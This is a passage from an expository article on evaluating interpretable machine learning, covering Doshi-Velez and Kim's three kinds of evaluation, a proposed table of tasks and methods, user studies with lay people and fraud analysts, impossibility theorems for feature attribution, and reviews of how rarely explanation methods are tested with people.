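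They also allowed functionally-grounded evaluation where human experiments would be unethical or a method is not yet mature. The second exception is rather broad, because almost every new method is immature and researchers can keep postponing tests with people.

*Interpretable Machine Learning: Moving from Mythos to Diagnostics* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) added that we should expect a method to do well on the proxy it was designed for, and that competing methods with other aims will probably do worse. Comparing methods on that proxy may therefore reveal little about which is more useful.

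### How a tree can win one test and fail the next

Suppose that researchers compare the shallow pneumonia tree with a deeper one. The two are equally accurate overall, and doctors who use neither miss 12 of every 100 cases. All the numbers here are invented:

| Evaluation | Measure | Shallow tree | Deeper tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally-grounded | Maximum number of questions per patient | 3 | 6 |
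| Human-grounded | Outputs that lay people predict correctly | 95% | 80% |
| Application-grounded | Cases that doctors miss, out of 100 | 12 | 8 |

The shallow tree is easier to follow, but it doesn't help the doctors. This could happen if it includes only fever, cough and breathing rate, which they check anyway, while the deeper tree covers unusual combinations of symptoms that they tend to overlook.

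A tree can also fail at the middle level. An algorithm might limit a tree to three questions by combining several laboratory values into a formula in each one. That tree would still score better on the number of questions than a tree with six plain questions, but lay people might make more mistakes using it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. A team that claims its algorithm finds shorter trees needs only to count questions. If it claims that people can follow the trees, it has to test people, and if it claims that the trees help doctors, it should test doctors or at least run a human experiment on a closely related task. Under this rule, a team can't claim a medical benefit on the basis of a count. The rule doesn't specify how closely related a task must be, which matters because the test with lay people in the invented example favours the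 wrong tree.

The three kinds of evaluation would be more useful together if researchers knew how results at one level relate to results at another. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed three open questions about this:

1. Which proxies are best for which real applications? For example, does the number of questions in a tree predict how many cases doctors will miss?
2. What must a simplified task keep from the real one? The test with lay people might need a time limit, or participants who already know some of what the tree contains.
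3. Which qualities of an explanation should a proxy capture? The number of questions may matter less than whether each question uses familiar terms.

### A table of tasks and methods

To answer these questions with data, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table in which each row is a real task and each column is a method. Each cell contains the method's measured performance on that task, so one cell might record how well the shallow tree helped doctors identify pneumonia. They suggested that algorithms could then search the table for hidden factors that explain why certain methods suit certain tasks. Streaming services use a similar technique to recommend films based on the ratings of people with shared tastes.

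The technique, called matrix factorization, approximates the table *M* using two smaller tables, *U* and *V*, such that *M* ≈ *UV*ᵀ. Each row of *U* contains a few numbers that describe a task, and each row of *V* contains the same number of values describing a method. The algorithm estimates a cell of *M* by multiplying the task's first number by the method's first number, doing the same for the remaining pairs, and adding the results.

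A small case with new invented numbers shows how this works. The cells contain the extra correct decisions per 100 that people make with each method, and the numbers in brackets are the hidden factors:

| Task | Shallow tree (4, 1) | Full list of feature weights (1, 4) | Typical examples (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying pneumonia at the bedside (3, 1) | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Studying a large genetic dataset (1, 3) | 7 | 13 | 8 |
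| Removing abusive posts | 9 | 6 | ? |

The first cell, for instance, is 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. Nobody has tested typical examples on abusive posts, but we can find the task's factors from the two known results in that row. If the factors are *a* and *b*, then 4*a* + *b* = 9 and *a* + 4*b* = 6, so *a* = 2 and *b* = 1. The predicted value of the missing cell is 2 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 6. A team could conclude that the tree is the most promising method for this task without running the third study.

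The calculation doesn't show what the factors mean, and other sets of numbers would reproduce the table equally well. The first factor might be the need for a quick answer and the second the need for completeness, but this is a guess. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected researchers to form hypotheses about the factors and test them over several rounds. This table is too small to show that two factors are enough, since two factors can always fit two complete rows exactly. The cells also need a common scale, and it isn't obvious how to compare a correct diagnosis with a discovery in genetics.

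The main obstacle is the expense of running a study in a real application for every cell. Ten tasks and ten methods would require 100 studies. With twenty experts per study, that would mean 2,000 participants if nobody took part twice. Researchers can score a new prediction algorithm on an existing dataset for almost nothing, but to evaluate a new explanation method they need people to use it.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed shared repositories of problems that require human input. One might contain clinical cases in which the clinician can see things missing from the patient record given to the model. Another might contain loan decisions that a lawyer checks for discrimination. Ideally, each repository would come with experts who had agreed to test methods for pay. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought crowdsourcing tools could overcome the technical difficulties, which seems optimistic for tasks that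 need doctors or lawyers.

### Factors that might matter

Researchers can guess the hidden factors and test their guesses in cheaper, human-grounded experiments instead of waiting for the full table. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed four candidate factors for tasks and five for methods, and described both lists as incomplete. The factors for methods concern cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation.

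| Applies to | Factor | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Global or local | An astronomer wants general patterns in how galaxies form, while a rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for one decision |
| Tasks | Area and severity of incompleteness | The problem statement may leave out inputs, constraints or costs, and "stop if an obstacle is within 2 metres" leaves out much less than "drive safely" |
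| Tasks | Time | A decision at the bedside must be quick, while a scientist may spend hours on an explanation |
| Tasks | Expertise | A clinician may think of autism and ADHD together, as developmental conditions |
| Methods | Form of the chunks | They may be raw features, named groups such as "neurological disorder", or typical examples |
| Methods | Number of chunks | One example contains more information than one feature, so people may not be able to handle as many |
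| Methods | Structure | An explanation may define larger units in terms of smaller ones |
| Methods | Monotonicity and other interactions | Chunks may combine in simple ways, as when the output only ever rises with a feature, or in complicated ones |
| Methods | Uncertainty | An explanation may include probabilities, which people may or may not understand |

The slides illustrate chunks with two rows of letters: "LMCI, AIU, PSNI" and "ICML, UAI, NIPS". Both contain the same eleven letters, but a machine-learning researcher will read the second row as three chunks, because each group is the name of a conference. Someone from outside the field may still see eleven. The number of chunks depends on the reader as well as the explanation, and a proxy that counts features or questions does not capture this.

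It is also unclear whether expertise belongs to the task or the method. The paper treats it as a property of the task, but Kim and Doshi-Velez listed "audience training" among the factors for methods. The paper suggests that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they already know. If so, a proxy that rewards small models would favour the wrong explanation for experts.

Doshi-Velez and Kim asked researchers to use these factors as a shared vocabulary, and to report four things about their work:

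1. how the problem statement is incomplete
2. whether the evaluation is application-grounded, human-grounded or functionally-grounded
3. which factors of the task are relevant
4. which factors of the method they are exploring

For the pneumonia tree, a team might report that the patient records leave out some of what a doctor can see, and that it tested the tree with doctors on real cases. It would also report that the doctors had two minutes to decide about one patient, and that the tree had at most three questions, in familiar medical terms and without probabilities. Someone with a similar task could then judge whether the result is likely to apply. Such a report takes almost no work, unlike the table, and would be useful even if nobody completed the table.

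### Attempts to fill the table

No published work in this line of research contains the full table of expert performance on real tasks. Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, described the table as a proposed project and suggested starting from the factors instead. In their approach, a designer first finds out what kind of explanation the user needs, then builds a method to provide it or shows that this is impossible. A chemist, for example, might ask for explanations in a language that describes parts of molecules. The approach avoids testing every combination, but it assumes that users can say what they need.

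Chen and colleagues drew a map with methods at the top, uses at the bottom, and a cloud between them to represent the lack of well-established connections. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) still called matching methods to tasks "a grand challenge". It proposed describing explanations by measurable properties, such as how faithful they are, how much effort they take to understand and how much they change when the input changes slightly. If researchers knew which properties a task requires, they could rule out unsuitable methods by calculation before testing the rest with people.

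Colin and colleagues tested six attribution methods in three scenarios with 1,150 online participants, who had to predict the outputs of an image classifier. A score above 1 means that people who had seen explanations predicted better than people who had not. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights image regions, had the best score (1.34) when the classifier used the background to tell huskies from wolves. It scored 1.10 on leaf classification, where three other methods did better. On a set of images half of which the classifier had misclassified, it scored 0.90, the lowest of the six, and no method scored above 1.00.

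The best method depended on the task, as Doshi-Velez and Kim had expected. But the participants were lay people working on simplified tasks, so these results are human-grounded. Testing one method in one scenario cost about $50, so all eighteen combinations cost roughly $900, which would not pay for many hours of doctors' time.

Doshi-Velez later worked on a way to avoid most of the studies. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) considered it impractical to test every combination of explanation and task on people. They first ran the experiments on simulated users, which were small decision trees trained to do the participants' task, and then tested only the most promising cases on people. Their grid had three tasks and four types of explanation. The final analysis included 156 participants,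 who made decisions about imaginary aliens so that prior knowledge could not help them. The grid's columns are properties of explanations, such as sparsity, rather than particular methods. This makes the results easier to apply to new methods, but it may not shorten the list of things to test by much, since a survey they cite contains more than 100 mathematical definitions of such properties.

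## What later experiments and literature reviews found

### Tests of the proposed factors

About a year after publishing their list of factors, Doshi-Velez and Kim began to test some of them with colleagues. The first study, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* by Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), consisted of six experiments with 100 people each. Participants saw a short set of rules about which foods an alien liked or which medicines suited it, along with some facts about the alien and a recommendation. They had to check whether the recommendation followed from the rules. The researchers used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. They wrote the rules themselves to control the number of lines, the number of items in each outcome, how often a condition appeared, and the number of new concepts.

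The researchers used the new concepts to test cognitive chunks. In one rule set, an alien that is checking the news or coughing counts as "windy". The rules could either define "windy" on a separate line and then use the name, or spell out "checking the news or coughing" wherever it applied. The researchers expected the name to save time.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 150 people for each experiment and added two tasks. Participants still checked recommendations, but they also had to make one by following the rules and say whether changing one fact would alter the answer. The table shows roughly how many seconds each change to the explanation added to the time people took to answer correctly. The ranges cover the food and medicine versions.

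| Change to the rule set | 2018 study | 2019 study |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.3–3.8 | 1.0–1.2 |
| One more item in each outcome | 1.3–1.7 | 1.6–2.4 |
| One more appearance of a condition | 2.1–2.4 | 0.9–1.9 |
| One more new concept | 4.6–8.4 | 5.9–6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 11.8–15.3 | 7.9–13.0 |

Names slowed readers down in both studies, contrary to the hypothesis. This may be because each name needs a line to define it, and the rule sets introduced three concepts on average. In the 2018 study, three extra lines would account for 10 or 11 seconds of the 12-to-15-second delay. In the 2019 study, a line added only about a second, so the extra lines leave most of the delay unexplained. Readers may also have lost time looking back and forth between the definition and the rule.

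The result may not apply to groups with familiar names, which neither study tested. Participants had to learn the arbitrary label "windy" on the spot, while a doctor already knows what "neurological disorder" means. Familiarity is also what makes "ICML" a single chunk for a machine-learning researcher.

The changes had much less effect on accuracy. In the medicine version of the 2018 study, people made slightly more mistakes with longer rule sets and slightly fewer with more new concepts. In the 2019 study, none of the changes had a statistically significant effect. But the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and excluded anyone who failed the practice questions. They analysed answers from 452 of the 600 people in the first study and 367 of the 900 in the second. The results therefore describe careful readers without a time limit. Lage and colleagues pointed out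 that under time pressure, the same difficulties might lead to errors instead of delays.

The pattern was similar for all three tasks. Questions about a changed fact took 9 to 21 seconds longer than making a recommendation, but new concepts had the largest effect in both. This similarity somewhat supports Doshi-Velez and Kim's hope that general principles exist. The results also help researchers choose proxies. Designers of rule sets had worked to reduce the overlap between rules, but repeated conditions slowed readers only slightly.

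### Simplified tasks and real decisions

Lage and colleagues did not test whether such results carry over to real tasks. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a simplified task with a more realistic one. Participants saw photographs of 24 meals, and a simulated AI system judged whether each meal's fat content was above a certain percentage. The system was right 75% of the time and explained its answers by either showing four similar meals or listing the ingredients it had recognized.

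In the first experiment, 183 people knew the meals' true fat content and predicted the system's answer, as in forward simulation. In the second, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the system's advice.

| Measure | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it when predicting the system's answers | 62% | 38% |
| People who preferred it when judging meals | 37% | 63% |
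| Correct predictions of the system's answers | 64% | 64% |
| Correct judgments when the system was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgments when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the simplified prediction task, people appeared to understand both explanations equally well and preferred the one that showed similar meals. When people judged the meals themselves, they preferred the explanation that listed ingredients, but were worse at catching the system's mistakes with it. Neither the results of the prediction task nor people's opinions predicted which explanation would better help them catch those mistakes.

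Explanations still helped overall. People judged 46% of meals correctly on their own, 68% when they saw the system's answer, and 74% when they also saw an explanation.

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that the difference between the tasks came from mental effort. People have to study the explanation to predict the system's answer, but they can judge a meal without reading it. In a follow-up study, eleven people talked through their reasoning while judging the meals, and eight preferred the similar meals, as in the prediction task. Talking may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

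This suggests that a simplified task should leave people free to ignore the explanation, which would partly answer Doshi-Velez and Kim's question about what such a task must keep from the real one. However, the second experiment was itself rather artificial, since the online workers who judged the photographs had little at stake.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

Two studies with professional fraud analysts show that application-grounded evaluations can also produce conflicting results. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus and colleagues (2021) worked with an online retailer whose model gives every payment a risk score. The retailer automatically accepts payments with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and analysts review the rest. Analysts were faster but less accurate when they saw the score than when they saw only the transaction data. Adding explanations restored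 much of the lost accuracy.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the study with the same three analysts and the same transactions, redistributed so that no analyst reviewed one they had already seen. The new study was also more realistic in several ways. Half of the transactions in the first study were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the cases reviewed in practice. In the new study, analysts could also pass a suspicious case to a senior colleague, as they do at work.

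The most important change was to measure success by what errors cost the retailer instead of by accuracy, which treats all mistakes alike. Wrongly blocking a legitimate $100 order counts as an $80 loss, because the customer may pay another way or never return. Approving a fraudulent $100 order counts as a $300 loss, which includes the lost goods, bank charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The researchers divided the total cost of these errors by the value of all the legitimate orders, counting each $100 spent as $400 to allow for the customer's future purchases.

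Each condition covered 500 transactions. Two of them used fake explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each case passed to a senior analyst.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Value lost to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
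| Data and risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP explanation | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter explanation | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Data, score and LIME explanation | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

None of the three real methods, all feature attributions, significantly changed the value lost compared with the score alone, and together they made the analysts slower. The fake explanations led to similar results. Yet analysts felt surer of their decisions with the real explanations, giving the highest confidence rating 27% to 36% of the time, compared with 24% for the score alone.

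With only three analysts, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. The analysts also went through the conditions in a fixed order, beginning with the data alone, so practice may explain some of the gain in speed. Still, the contrast with the earlier study suggests that an evaluation needs not only real users and a real task, but also a share of fraud, a set of choices and a measure of success that match the job.

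These experiments are from 2018 to 2022, and none of them tested explanations of large language models.

### A mathematical limit on proxies

Kim also worked with Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques and Pang Wei Koh on a theoretical result about functionally-grounded evaluation. Their paper, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), proves that for sufficiently flexible models, such as neural networks, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks. One of these tasks is determining whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output. Sundararajan and colleagues had used completeness to justify integrated gradients. Linearity means that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their separate attributions.

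Even when an attribution method satisfies completeness, readers can't tell from its attributions whether a slight increase in a feature would raise or lower the model's output. Suppose two models each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1 over this range. The second's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls back to 1. Completeness requires both attributions to equal 1, the total change in output. But if the input increases slightly beyond 1 and each trend continues, the first model's output rises and the second's falls.

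The theorems show that completeness and linearity don't guarantee that an attribution is useful, but they don't show how often attributions fail in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended defining the task first, then querying the model directly. In the example, someone could increase the input slightly and see how the output changes.

### How researchers adopted the taxonomy

The terms for the three kinds of evaluation became common in later research. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) uses them to classify the user studies in its literature review, and borrows part of Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability for its own definition of an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues presented their fraud study as application-grounded. Moshkovitz and colleagues still used the taxonomy in 2026, but criticized researchers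 for treating the three levels in isolation from one another.

Some researchers changed the categories as they adopted them. Buçinca and colleagues counted their meal judgments as application-grounded because the participants, though not experts, were the intended kind of user. Doshi-Velez and Kim had wanted experiments with people to come first, but Nauta and colleagues were more favourable to functionally-grounded evaluation. They collected automated tests for twelve properties of explanations, such as correctness and compactness, and hoped developers would use these measures to train models.

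Later sources mention the tutorial less often than the paper. A university course page from 2019 included the tutorial's slides, and Kim gave further tutorials on interpretability.

### How often researchers test explanations with people

Three literature reviews reported very different figures for how often researchers test their explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020, and found user studies in 22%. About a quarter of these studies involved domain experts, so roughly 5% of all the papers had an application-grounded evaluation. A third of the papers offered only selected examples that looked convincing.

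Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of academic literature. Only 128 (0.7%) included a test with people. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of the 617 conference papers they reviewed, while 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness.

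| Review | Papers | How the reviewers identified human tests | Share with human tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 | Read the main text of every paper | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 | Searched titles and abstracts, then checked 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 | Asked a language model about every paper | 11% |

The lowest figure is low mostly because of how the search worked. Suh and colleagues checked a paper only if its title or abstract contained a word such as "human" or "user" closely followed by one such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". The list did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 doctors" would not match. The search also missed experiments described only in the body of a paper. Nora Smith, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that it quickly becomes difficult to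 decide whether a paper uses human evaluators.

The total of 18,254 also includes any paper that mentions explainable AI in its title or abstract, even if it makes no claim about human understanding. Suh and colleagues acknowledged that some work, such as using explanations for scientific discovery, may not need a user study. They argued that even if they had undercounted by a factor of ten, the share would be only 7%. The 0.7% is therefore better treated as a minimum than an estimate.

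The other two figures are more comparable, but they don't prove that user studies became rarer. The two reviews covered different conferences, and Moshkovitz and colleagues included papers that did not introduce a method. In a smaller check of two 2025 conferences, one on computer vision and one on language processing, they found user studies in about a fifth of the papers. Their language model also disagreed with a human reader on 3 of 25 test questions. That 12% error rate is large compared with a figure of 11%, although user studies may be easier to recognize than some of the other things they asked about.

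Neither review suggests that testing with people became more common after 2017. Nauta and colleagues found that the share of papers that did this stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, even as researchers relied less on selected examples and more on quantitative measures. This is limited evidence about the effect of Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal, because nobody knows what the share would have been without it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also noted that user studies are more common at human-computer interaction conferences, whose papers they did not count.

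### The quality of user studies

In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) analysed 607 papers with user studies and found that most of the studies had weaknesses such as poor reproducibility, no comparison with a baseline, or no placebo explanations like the random features in the fraud experiment. The studies also tended to be far from real users and real applications. The 607 papers are nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found, which is another sign that Suh and colleagues' search missed most papers with user studies.

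Suh and colleagues found similar problems in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and some relied on only two or three experts. Many researchers simply asked people whether they found something explainable, or had them compare a new method with an obviously worse one. This is weak evidence, because people's preferences and confidence did not match their performance in the experiments with meals and payments.

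### Why earlier calls had little effect

Moshkovitz and colleagues considered why calls for better evaluation, including Doshi-Velez and Kim's, had not led to cumulative progress. They blamed a mismatch between what an explanation is supposed to achieve, how researchers test it and how people use it, rather than a lack of awareness of the problem. Researchers often develop a method before deciding what it is for, so later results cannot be compared against a common goal.

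Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used post-hoc explanations gives some support to this account. About half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement, and 47% because it was popular, but only 29% because rigorous research supported it. About 44% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and only four people had run a user study to check whether explanations were correct. Yet 76% said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to respond, and the fraud analysts' confidence is another reason to be cautious about such reports.

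Moshkovitz and colleagues proposed choosing a task first and then testing whether an automated measure predicts how well people perform it. This is close to Doshi-Velez and Kim's first open question, about which proxies suit which applications. Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked reviewers to give credit for defining a problem or designing an evaluation, because better evaluation methods will not spread if conferences mainly reward new algorithms.

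In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned towards practical problems. Researchers taking this approach judge a method by whether it helps with a real task, as they do in Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation. But application-grounded evaluation also requires people to do the task with the help of an explanation. A team that uses a model's internal activity to detect dangerous behaviour can measure how often the detector is right without showing anyone an explanation. This can show that the method is useful, but not that it makes the model easier for people to understand.
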